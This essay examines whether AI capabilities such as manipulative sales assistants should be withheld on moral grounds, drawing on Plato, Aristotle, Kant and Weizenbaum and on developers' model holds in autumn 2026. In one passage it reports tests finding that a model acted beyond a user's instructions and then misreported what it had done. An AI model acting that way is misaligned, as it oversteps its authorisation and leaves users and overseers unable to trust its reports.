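# Whether some AI capabilities should be withheld on moral grounds even when they are profitable

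## What it means to withhold an AI capability, and on what grounds

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software or changing a person's opinion in conversation, whether or not anyone uses it. Withholding a capability means deciding not to build, release, sell or permit it, either entirely or for certain users or uses. AI companies withhold capabilities fairly often, usually because a product would lose money, a law forbids it or they do not yet trust it to be safe. A harder question is whether they should also withhold capabilities that would sell well, break no law and work exactly as intended, on the ground that offering them is wrong. The leading examples are large-scale manipulation and tools that take over people's judgement.

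Suppose an online clothes shop installs an AI sales assistant that stores its conversations with customers and learns from them when each customer is least able to resist an offer. One woman buys when she cannot sleep. A man who has just quarrelled with his son spends twice what he usually does, and a student will buy almost anything on the day her loan arrives. The assistant waits for those moments and then makes its suggestion in a friendly tone. It makes no false claims, the clothes are good, the prices match the website and the shop accepts returns. Purchases rise by a fifth. Suppose also that no law where the shop trades forbids any of this, that nobody outside the shop can access the data, and that the software never does anything its makers did not intend. The company that supplies the assistant makes money, but many people would still think it should not sell it.

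### Forms of withholding

The supplier could refuse at several points. The furthest-reaching option is not to do the research at all, so that before any product exists, the company never learns how sleeplessness or grief changes what people buy. The company would stop this early because published research is hard to take back. But the same findings could help people who want to protect shoppers, such as a bank that offers to delay large payments made at three in the morning.

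A company can instead do the research and decline to build the product. A competitor may then use the knowledge, but the company has given no one a working tool. Building the tool without releasing it is a weaker form of withholding still, because the developer can use the tool in-house and a thief can copy it. Developers take the risk of theft seriously. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

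Restricted release is weaker still. It means giving a model or feature only to selected users, or to the public only after a delay. The AI company Anthropic did this with a preview of its model Claude Mythos because it was worried by the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. As Forrest recounts in *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, Anthropic informed the US government and gave the preview, under the name Project Glasswing, to organisations that matter to critical infrastructure, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Selecting users makes sense for hacking skill, because the same ability helps both attackers and people who want to repair flaws, and a developer can look for the second group. Selection helps much less with the sales assistant, because its user is the shop and the software exploits someone else's weak moments. Vetting shops for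 competence or good security would not prevent that exploitation.

The mildest form of withholding is to keep selling the capability but forbid certain uses of it. A developer can prohibit those uses in its terms of service, train the model to refuse them, or filter requests. For example, it might allow a shopping assistant to recommend a coat that suits a customer's budget, but forbid it to time the recommendation by the customer's mood. This may be the only practical form for a general-purpose model, because the ability to write a well-timed sales message is hard to separate from the ability to write a well-timed letter of condolence.

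Any of these refusals can be permanent or last a few weeks. A government can also impose them on a company that would rather sell.

### Grounds for withholding

The reason for a refusal matters because it determines when the refusal ends. One way to identify the reason is to ask what would have to change before the company offered the product.

A supplier that withholds a capability on commercial grounds does so only while releasing it would lose money. It may drop the sales assistant solely because customers who feel cornered may stop coming back. If a later version kept them loyal, the supplier would have no reason left to withhold it. A supplier that withholds a capability on legal grounds can release it once the law changes or the order is lifted. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, which the company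 had already released to the public, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. A company in that position has to comply whatever it thinks of the product.

Another ground is "not until it is safe". The company believes that a release now would expose people to harm, through malfunction or misuse, and it intends to go ahead once its safeguards are good enough. This ground is moral because the company gives up revenue to keep strangers from getting hurt, even if it also fears lawsuits. Developers make such conditions explicit with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the points at which a model may pose severe risks "critical capability levels", and it sets out ways to reduce each type of risk.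 A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, and it released the model in September 2026 with stronger controls, as IANS reported in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

The remaining ground is that a capability is wrong to offer even if it works as intended. A developer can answer this objection only by changing what the product is for. Better engineering would make the sales assistant more objectionable, because the assistant would find each customer's weak moments more accurately.

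### The holds of autumn 2026

Between late September and the end of November 2026, three leading developers each disclosed that they were holding back models. OpenAI had done this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, but the 2026 decisions came close together and concerned products that the companies clearly expected to sell. All three gave reasons of the "not until it is safe" kind.

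OpenAI acted first, on 28 September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", in a statement that IANS quoted from *The Washington Post*. This fault matters more in an agent, a system that carries out steps on a computer by itself, than in a program that only answers questions, because the user may have given the agent access to files and accounts.

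OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and never released it, but customers lost only an upgrade, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. In the same few days, OpenAI launched a cheaper model, which its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional work at a fifth of the price. The company had a successor ready by 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), after a gap of about seven weeks.

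Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. His point applies to all three holds, because in each case the company set the standard, ran or commissioned the tests and announced the result.

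On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but withheld it from the public over concerns about misuse. Google described Argon as especially good at finding and fixing critical software flaws, and hackers could use the same skill to attack banks or hospitals. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google gave access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and, according to Hürriyet Daily News, was voluntarily giving the US government early access too. It had also built the model to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it restricted both who could use Argon and what they could use it for.

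Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. The hold lasted thirteen days. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and subscribers to Google's paid AI plans began to receive the model in the Gemini app (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). Thirteen days may have been long enough for testers to find the worst problems, but the delay cost Google so little that it is weak evidence that a company will give up profit for moral reasons.

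On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found these filters, which look for signs that someone is using a model to do harm, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. This is unusual among these cases, since developers normally keep using the models they withhold from the public.

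The same essay announced that Anthropic would also delay building its next model, a separate decision that some news reports conflated with the pause on releases. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would be extended if safety work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers kept the models they had.

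*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development down but calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the belief that companies can build AI safely. The essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. Even then, the justification for stopping would be that AI had turned out not to be safe.

### Why the working product is the hard case

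OpenAI held back a model that did things its users had not asked for. Google and Anthropic were worried that outsiders would use a good tool to commit crimes. The sales assistant, by contrast, serves the customer it was built for in the way its makers intended, and the objection is to that intended use. It has no defect comparable to Baronchelli's faulty brake, and testers looking for malfunctions and break-ins would pass it.

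"Unsafe" can be stretched to cover the sales assistant's harm to the people it talks to, but engineers can then no longer use the word to identify what to fix. They could make GPT-6.1 Astra report its work more accurately and still have the product they set out to build. Removing the sales assistant's knowledge of weak moments would leave them with a different product, and probably a less profitable one. The harm is also more open to dispute than the harm of a hacked hospital, because the woman who bought a coat at three in the morning may be happy with it. The claim that the shop still did something wrong depends on a view about how people may treat each other, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that. Accepting the objection also means giving up the income permanently, whereas Google gave up thirteen days of it.

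Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by any means, fair or unfair, so an assistant that convinces someone by truthfully pointing out that one coat is warmer than another is persuading. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative, but timing an offer for when someone can't sleep is a fair example of what most people mean by the word. Autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own life by their own reasons. Engineers also use the word for machines that run without supervision, but in this debate it refers to people.

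Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the ability to judge well what to aim at and what to do in a particular situation. The customer needs it to decide whether to buy a coat, and the supplier needs it to decide whether to sell the assistant. An assistant could weaken this ability even without manipulating anyone. Suppose the shop offered another assistant that never exploited customers but chose and ordered their clothes so well that they stopped thinking about what to wear. That may be no loss with clothes, but an assistant that did the same for a person's friendships or vote would leave them with little practice in judging things that most people think they ought to judge for themselves.

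People hold six competing views about what to do with such products. One is that power is worth only as much as the wisdom guiding it. Another is that some tools corrupt the judgement of those who make and use them, and a third is that manipulating people wrongs them whatever the outcome. The others are that people should be free to buy what they want, that refusing to sell is pointless because a rival will sell instead, and that the public should set the limits. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions: what AI does to people's judgement, what profit pushes companies to do, whether refusals last, and whether anyone can draw a workable line between what to sell and what to withhold.

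## The argument that power is worth only as much as the wisdom guiding it

On this view, a capability has no value of its own. It does good when used by someone who can judge what to do with it, and otherwise does more harm the better it works. Philosophers call this a conditional good, something that is good only when something else, such as wisdom or a good will, directs it. The argument goes back to Plato's *Euthydemus* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924).

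### Socrates' argument

In the dialogue Socrates talks to a young man called Cleinias while two sophists, professional teachers of debate, look on. He wants to show them how to make someone eager to become wise. He and Cleinias have already agreed that people are happy when they have plenty of good things, such as money and health, and Socrates now asks how those things make anyone happy. His reasoning runs as follows:

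1. Good things make people happy only by benefiting them.
2. They benefit their owner only if he uses them. Food does nothing for a person who never eats it, and a carpenter gets nothing from his tools and wood if he builds nothing.
3. The owner must also use them rightly. Wrong use is worse than no use, because it does harm, while leaving a thing alone does neither harm nor good.
4. Knowledge brings about right use. A carpenter works wood rightly because he knows carpentry, and the same goes for using money, health and beauty.
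5. A person without sense makes fewer mistakes by doing less, and so does less harm and is less miserable.
6. People do less when they are poor, weak, cowardly or slow than when they are rich, strong, brave or quick.

Socrates concludes that the things people call good are worth nothing in themselves. They are greater goods when wisdom guides them, but when ignorance guides them they are "greater evils than their opposites", and the more capable they are of serving ignorance, the worse they are.

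The comparison with carpentry is weaker than it looks, because a carpenter's knowledge covers how to make a table, not whether anyone should have one. Klosko (1987), in *Socrates on Goods and Happiness*, points out that Plato's early dialogues never specify the knowledge that is supposed to guide a whole life. The claim that a foolish person is better off doing less also has a gap. He would make fewer mistakes but also have fewer lucky successes, and Socrates counts only the mistakes. Doing less is better for him only if the mistakes outweigh the successes.

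Socrates is also talking about harm to the owner. The clothes shop with the AI sales assistant does not look miserable, since its sales have risen by a fifth and the loss falls on its customers. Socrates has an answer in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, where, as Klosko recounts, he calls committing injustice the greatest of evils and holds that the victim is better off than the wrongdoer. Few shopkeepers would accept that, but the case for withholding can instead count harm to everyone the power affects, as most modern versions do.

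### Two conclusions, and only one about withholding

Socrates' reasoning implies that foolish people do less harm with less power, which is a reason to withhold a capability. But he concludes instead that everyone should try by all available means to become as wise as possible. That advice gives no reason to withhold anything, because a company could follow it by paying for a great deal of education while still selling everything it makes.

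Socrates says that poor sight and hearing, among other things, make a foolish person do less, but he does not propose taking abilities away from the foolish. Jones (2013), in *Wisdom and Happiness in Euthydemus 278–282*, reads the passage as an argument for making the pursuit of wisdom the central concern of one's life, which fits Socrates' stated purpose. Using the passage to defend withholding therefore requires further premises, for example that people will not become wise in time and that somebody is entitled to limit their power until they do.

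Socrates and Cleinias assume that wisdom can be taught. Cleinias says he thinks it can, and Socrates thanks him for sparing them a long inquiry. If people cannot learn wisdom, or learn it more slowly than their tools improve, limiting the tools may be the only way to act on the argument.

### Whether wisdom or a good will is the condition

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates reasons in the same way about health, strength, beauty and wealth, all of which sometimes harm the people who have them. He then extends the point to qualities of mind. Courage without sense is only boldness, which harms the bold person, and quickness of mind and a good memory are also harmful when folly guides them. He infers that virtue, since it always benefits, must be wholly or partly a kind of wisdom. His point about qualities of mind is closer to the case of AI than any argument about money, since AI companies mostly sell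 intelligence.

Two thousand years later, Kant opened *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (better known as the *Groundwork*) with a similar claim, but named a good will where Socrates had named knowledge. He wrote that intelligence, wit, courage and perseverance are desirable in many respects but can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is not good. He said the same of power, riches and health. He even included self-control and calm deliberation, arguing that a villain's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable.

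A product can fail the condition of knowledge or the condition of good will without failing both. A well-meaning engineer who releases a tool without seeing what it will do lacks knowledge. The shop that runs the sales assistant knows a great deal, including when each customer is weakest, but wants to use that knowledge in the wrong way. A policy aimed only at ignorance would therefore not cover the shop.

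In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target one has set. It deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good character, because wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. Naturally good dispositions are not enough either. Aristotle compares a person who has them but lacks reason to a strong body that stumbles badly because it cannot see. He thought Socrates was right that nobody could have the virtues without practical wisdom, but wrong to treat them as forms of it.

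In Aristotle's terms the sales assistant is a piece of cleverness for hire. It takes the shop's target as given and finds the means.

### A simple model

Scholars disagree about what kind of value Socrates thinks ordinary goods have. Dentsoras (2019) sets out several readings in *Virtue and Proper Use in Plato's Euthydemus and Stoicism*. On the reading he attributes to Panos Dimas and Julia Annas, possessions only widen the range of what a person can do. A simple algebraic model, which is an illustration and not Plato's own, makes this idea easier to examine.

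Let k be the amount of power someone has, for instance the number of people a persuasive system can reach. Let w be the chance that they use it wisely, b the benefit per unit of power when they do, and h the harm per unit when they don't. The expected value of giving them the power is

k(wb − (1 − w)h).

The part in brackets is positive or negative depending on w, and k multiplies it, so more power enlarges the expected gain or loss but never turns a loss into a gain. The break-even point is w = h/(b + h). If unwise use does as much harm as wise use does good, a user has to be wise more than half the time for the expected result to be good. If it does nine times as much harm, the figure is 90 per cent. The formula also fills the gap in Socrates' reasoning about doing less, because it includes the lucky successes of foolish people.

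This version gives an odd answer to the question of how much power to hand over. Anyone above the break-even point should have as much as possible and anyone below it should have none. Most people would say instead that a decent driver may have a car but not a tank. One way to capture this is to let harm grow faster than benefit as power rises. Suppose that the harm from unwise use is h times k squared, while the benefit is still b times k. The expected value is then wbk − (1 − w)hk², and it is highest at

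k* = wb / (2(1 − w)h).

With b = 1 and h = 0.1, the results look like this:

| Chance of wise use (w) | Best level of power (k*) | Value at that level | Value if power is set at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | −104.5 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 20.3 | −4.8 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| 0.99 | 495 | 245 | 85 |

In the model, a user who is wise 95 per cent of the time should have 95 units of power. One who is wise 90 per cent of the time should have only 45, and giving that person 95 does more harm than good. The two users would be hard to tell apart in ordinary life, but the second makes twice as many mistakes, and at high levels of power mistakes largely determine the result. Halving the chance of a mistake roughly doubles the power a person can usefully hold, so the model supports Socrates' advice to seek wisdom at least as much as it supports withholding power.

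Everything in the table depends on the assumption that harm grows faster than power. That is plausible for weapons and for some kinds of persuasion. A tool that sways a hundred votes changes few elections, but one that sways a million can determine who governs everyone, including people it never reached. The simpler formula better fits overselling coats, because a million customers who each buy one coat too many lose about a million times what one customer loses. Both formulas also treat w as fixed, although using a tool may weaken the user's judgement.

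### Modern versions

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended the best-known recent version of this argument, most fully in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start from the claim that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, whereas a few states can now destroy the world and many more people may soon be able to. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they also give a reason to expect people's capacity for harm to exceed their capacity for benefit. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing one is enough to end it, while no single rescue secures them all. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the vaccination programme that eradicated it took ten years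 and had to reach every country. They argue that releasing a modified virus at major airports could kill as many people much faster.

Persson and Savulescu speculate that technological development became bad on balance around the middle of the twentieth century, when it produced the means to end all worthwhile life, and that it stays bad as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. They still reject the conclusion that it should stop. They see almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power, and they want science to continue so that researchers can find drugs or genetic treatments that make people more altruistic and fair-minded, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

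In *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's whole future, Ord (2020) makes a similar diagnosis but does not propose drugs as the remedy. Since the atomic bomb, humanity has had the power to destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". Ord hopes to close the gap by increasing wisdom, through better foresight and institutions that never allow a catastrophe. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described the precipice as a dangerous stretch of humanity's journey rather than a cliff from which people should pull back.

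Some people who build AI also make this argument. In *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, Luccioni and Bengio (2019) describe a "wisdom race" in which AI has advanced faster than personal and social wisdom, and they compare the result to a world where children can use nuclear bombs. They add that an unwise organisation can do great damage even if it means well and obeys the law. Their advice is closer to withholding than the philosophers' advice is, since they ask engineers to consider who will benefit or suffer from a technology before choosing to work on it.

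In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough for it. He also called the passage to powerful AI inevitable and recommended limited rules while evidence accumulates. In a later passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. Someone who believes that powerful AI is inevitable and that humanity may not be ready for it has reason to slow down where possible and to help those systems mature in the meantime. But when Amodei, who runs an AI company, calls powerful AI inevitable, he is predicting what companies like his own and governments will do.

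So the leading modern versions support the diagnosis much more than they support withholding as a cure. They also concern power in general, and general AI does an enormous number of useful things. The argument is easier to apply to a single product, because the supplier can at least list its likely users and uses.

### Goods that help even the foolish

An obvious objection is that some things, such as a painkiller for a toothache, are good for people however foolish they are. Dentsoras reports that the Peripatetics, Aristotle's later followers, resisted the argument in this way, saying that a tyrant's bad use of money does not show that money isn't good. Socrates himself seems to waver. Klosko points to a passage in the *Crito* where Socrates says that life is not worth living with a ruined body, which makes health matter in its own right.

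History also seems to support the objection. Ord notes that before the Industrial Revolution 95% of people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day, compared with about 10% when he wrote. Life expectancy rose from between 20 and 30 years to 72. If humanity's wisdom grew only falteringly over that period, then a huge increase in power greatly benefited a species that was still rather unwise.

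The case for withholding does not require the claim that goods are worthless in themselves. Suppose each unit of power also brings a benefit c that does not depend on wisdom. In the simpler formula, the break-even point falls to (h − c)/(b + h), and if c is larger than h, even someone with no wisdom is better off with the power. Automatic translation probably meets this condition, but a tool for finding the moment when a customer is least able to refuse probably does not, even though the customer still gets the product.

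If harm accelerates as power grows, a good result at one level of power is weak evidence about the next, so the historical record is less reassuring than it looks. In the model, a user who is wise 90 per cent of the time gains from every increase in power up to 45 but has lost the whole gain by 90. Ord thinks the gains were real but that nuclear weapons still brought the world close to losing everything. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine capabilities one at a time, but not to assume that the next one will turn out like the last.

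### Users who differ

Another objection is that a general refusal punishes careful people for the failings of careless ones. In the model, suppose half of a product's users are wise 95 per cent of the time and the other half 85 per cent. If everyone must have the same amount of power, the best amount is 45 and the average value is about 20. Separate limits of 95 for the wiser group and 28 for the other raise the average to nearly 29. Treating everyone alike therefore loses nearly 30 per cent of the value the supplier could have achieved by sorting them.

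Limiting a capability to suitable users works when the supplier can identify them, as Anthropic could with its Claude Mythos preview. This would be harder for a supplier of assistants that make people's decisions for them, because it cannot easily tell which customers will still think for themselves. It could ask them, but those with the worst judgement are likely to misjudge that too. And when a bad choice hurts only the person who makes it, critics could call a refusal to sell paternalistic.

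Wise users would mostly decline to buy the sales assistant, because a shopkeeper with practical wisdom would not want to catch customers at their weakest. This weakens the objection that the supplier should keep it on sale for their sake. A supplier that takes the objection seriously could still sell banks a protective tool based on the same research while withholding the assistant from shops.

### Judging who is wise

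Withholding power from the unwise seems to require someone who can recognise them. Plato raises this problem in the *Meno*, where Socrates says that if good people were good by nature, experts could pick them out in youth, and the city would guard them in the citadel more carefully than its gold. There are no such experts, and Socrates says he has looked for teachers of virtue without finding any. He then turns to Anytus, a respectable man whom the Athenians elect to their highest offices. Anytus later helped to prosecute Socrates, whom an Athenian jury sentenced to death.

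If Aristotle is right that only a good person can see what is worth aiming at, then people who lack wisdom will also fail to notice that they lack it, and a company's confidence in its own judgement is weak evidence that the judgement is sound. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) raises the same difficulty for Persson and Savulescu, arguing that if people are as morally deficient as the two philosophers believe, their deficiencies will shape any programme they design to correct them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds in *Better living through chemistry* that whoever improves other people's morals has power over them. He argues that even a machine that stepped in only when somebody chose to act immorally could leave people unfree, because freedom means not being under another's domination.

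Refusing to sell is a milder act than improving people against their will. The supplier of the sales assistant does not command anyone or treat anyone's mind. It has to decide what to do with its own product anyway, and it can base that decision on the product's purpose without ranking its customers by wisdom. The objection is stronger against a government that bans everyone from selling, or a company that keeps a withheld tool for itself. Such a company assumes that its own judgement is better than everyone else's. Axios quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". A developer that withholds a manipulative system because nobody is wise enough to use it should therefore stop using it too.

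Institutions can also reduce the danger without identifying who is wise. Ord tells the story of the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were bombarding with small depth charges during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, and on the three other submarines in the group that would have been enough to launch it. Savitsky also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who was on board by luck, and Arkhipov talked him out of it. The extra veto helped even though the navy had not identified Savitsky as unwise. An AI developer could likewise require several independent people to approve a risky release, without deciding which of them has the best judgement.

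### Wise AI advisers

The last objection is that AI may supply the wisdom that its users lack. Aristotle asked why people should acquire practical wisdom themselves if they can simply obey those who have it, as patients follow a doctor without studying medicine. He answered that doing the right thing is not enough to make someone good, because a good person also chooses the act for its own sake. This may matter less to a supplier worried about harm to customers, since a shopkeeper who follows good advice for poor reasons still does not bother the woman who cannot sleep.

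Software already advises people in narrow fields. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as a means of human enhancement, discusses systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis and considers whether people might one day consult several AI advisers, including a moral one. Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* favours imitation learning, in which a model is trained to copy particular people its developer considers wise. Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggests that AI laboratories may be making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion, and should perhaps aim for a wisdom explosion instead. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking.

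A more modest proposal is to build some of the habits of wise people into the software around a model. Under the scheme in *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a system would have to state three things before it acts: how far ahead it counts consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses nobody could undo or compensate for. The paper does not claim that this would make a machine wise in the human sense. For the sales assistant, however, someone would have to write down whether the customer's regret next month counts.

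If such advisers worked, they would matter a great deal, because in the model, advice that raised a user from 90 to 95 per cent would more than double the power that user could safely hold. It may also be a mistake to separate wisdom too sharply from intelligence. The philosopher John Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that making people morally better must consist largely in making them think better. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that, on this view, holding back cognitive enhancement until people are more moral would hold back moral enhancement too. By the same reasoning, a developer that withheld all powerful AI until people were wiser might be withholding something that could help them become wiser.

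This is a serious objection to withholding general models, but it does much less to defend the sales assistant, which nobody needs in order to build a good adviser. Building an adviser still requires judging wisdom, since a laboratory that trains a model on people it considers wise has to choose those people, and it might choose people who merely sound wise. Language models also have a lot of verbal mastery. *Complex Wisdom in the Euthydemus* treats the two sophists in Plato's dialogue, both brilliant talkers, as a warning about this skill, which philosophers need but which works equally well for hiding the truth.

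An adviser also has to reach the person whose judgement is at fault, and that person has to listen. The shop has no reason to install software that would advise it to give up a fifth of its sales. Its customer might want her own adviser, which would tell her at three in the morning to sleep before buying the coat. She would have to set it up when she was thinking clearly, leave it on when she wanted the coat, and hope that its maker did not also supply the shop's software.

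## The argument that some tools damage the judgement of those who build and use them

The argument about power and wisdom concerns how much power people can safely direct with the wisdom they already have. A tool may also change how wise its users are. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the 1970s that computers were already doing this. The way people treated a program he had written had alarmed him.

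### Weizenbaum's criteria

The program, ELIZA, was a chatbot from the mid-1960s whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's words into questions. It searched each sentence for keywords and ranked them, so a remark about "everybody" could produce the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of" (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). ELIZA understood nothing, but people quickly began to confide in it, and some of Weizenbaum's readers welcomed it as the beginning of automated therapy.

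In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) argued that officials had handed their decisions to computers while believing they still made policy. Teams of programmers had spent years patching together huge systems for the government and the military. By the time anyone used these systems, nobody understood how they worked, and no human was responsible for their answers. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree, but he thought nobody could do that with the Pentagon's systems.

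He objected to tools whose answers users could not check against explicit theories. He did not object to Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, because it rested on such theories and a user who thought its answer was wrong could check the mathematics. He also objected to the habit of asking "will it work?" where an ordinary person would ask "is it good?". Testers who pass the AI sales assistant because it works as intended ask only the first question.

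The article also addressed the people who build such tools. Weizenbaum asked whether speech recognition would be used mainly to spy on private conversations. He did not say the technology was necessarily evil, but he rejected the claim that it was inevitable, and he thought it immoral to build something on the excuse that someone else would. He wrote that the fundamental question for a scientist is "what shall I be?" rather than "what shall I do?". An engineer who spends years teaching software to find when each customer is most vulnerable may come to see people in general in terms of their vulnerabilities.

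In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum named two kinds of computer application that ought not to be attempted:

- Some projects should disgust any civilised person. His example was connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. He also included systems that replace a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", a phrase quoted by Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. A computer psychotherapist would be such a system.
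- Other projects have side effects that are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Speech recognition was his example. Developers should at least think very carefully before starting one, and should not pursue it at all unless it meets a pressing human need that nothing else can readily meet.

Joseph Weizenbaum worried about irreversibility because institutions reorganise themselves around their computers. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he argues that once a computer is thoroughly built into a structure, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole. A government that noticed its officials' judgement getting worse might therefore be unable to stop using the computers.

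Weizenbaum was less clear about whether the limits were permanent. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, quotes his rule that, since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" suggests that a wiser machine could take on those tasks. But in a passage quoted by Berry, Weizenbaum says that a computer's legal or psychiatric decisions, even if correct, would always rest on grounds no human being should accept. Angus also complains that Weizenbaum never explains what judgement is, except to say that it is more than calculation.

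### The replies of 1976

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the criteria would rule out far too much. Almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport has unforeseeable side effects. The exception for pressing needs softens this objection, but people have to agree on which needs are pressing. Weizenbaum said he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to refuse to act against their conscience. Buchanan replied that a scientist consulting a conscience that others cannot inspect does not necessarily make anyone safer.

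The Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) raised a similar doubt in a draft review for *The New York Times*. He agreed that machines able to interpret speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but said they might also free millions of office workers from the mindless job of typing out other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous, because people still argue about whether the world is better off for Gutenberg's and Faraday's work.

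Lederberg also questioned Weizenbaum's claim that seeing people as machines leads to treating them badly. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and his argument drew on that history. But the Nazis, Lederberg wrote, firmly believed in a special life force and thought their own people had more of it. This counterexample carries some weight because Weizenbaum's evidence that computers coarsen the people who work with them was mostly his own observation. It shows that people can be cruel without holding a mechanical view of human beings, though such a view could still make cruelty easier.

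John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, called the book moralistic and incoherent. He argued that if a task should not be done at all, giving it to a computer is not what makes it wrong, and he saw no objection to computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does terrible harm to the patient and some harm to the surgeon. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

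In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy said that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. This puts him closer to Weizenbaum than either man admitted. If a cure must leave the patient's personality and self-respect intact, Weizenbaum's fear is partly a prediction about whether machine therapy will cure anyone, which researchers can test. McCarthy also asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing an "obscenity", and he worried that people who heard the word would look for ways to stop the research.

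### What happened with speech recognition

Weizenbaum based his prediction on a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone communications leaving the country and using computers to sort them. He inferred that telephone calls were exempt only because computers could not yet understand speech.

He was largely right about that. The Intercept (2015) reported that the NSA had learned to turn intercepted speech into text on a vast scale. The transcripts were imperfect, but analysts could search them, whereas earlier there "weren't enough ears" to listen to everything. The Intercept (2018) reported that the agency had also learned to recognise speakers by turning a few spoken words into a "voiceprint" and comparing it almost instantly with others in a database.

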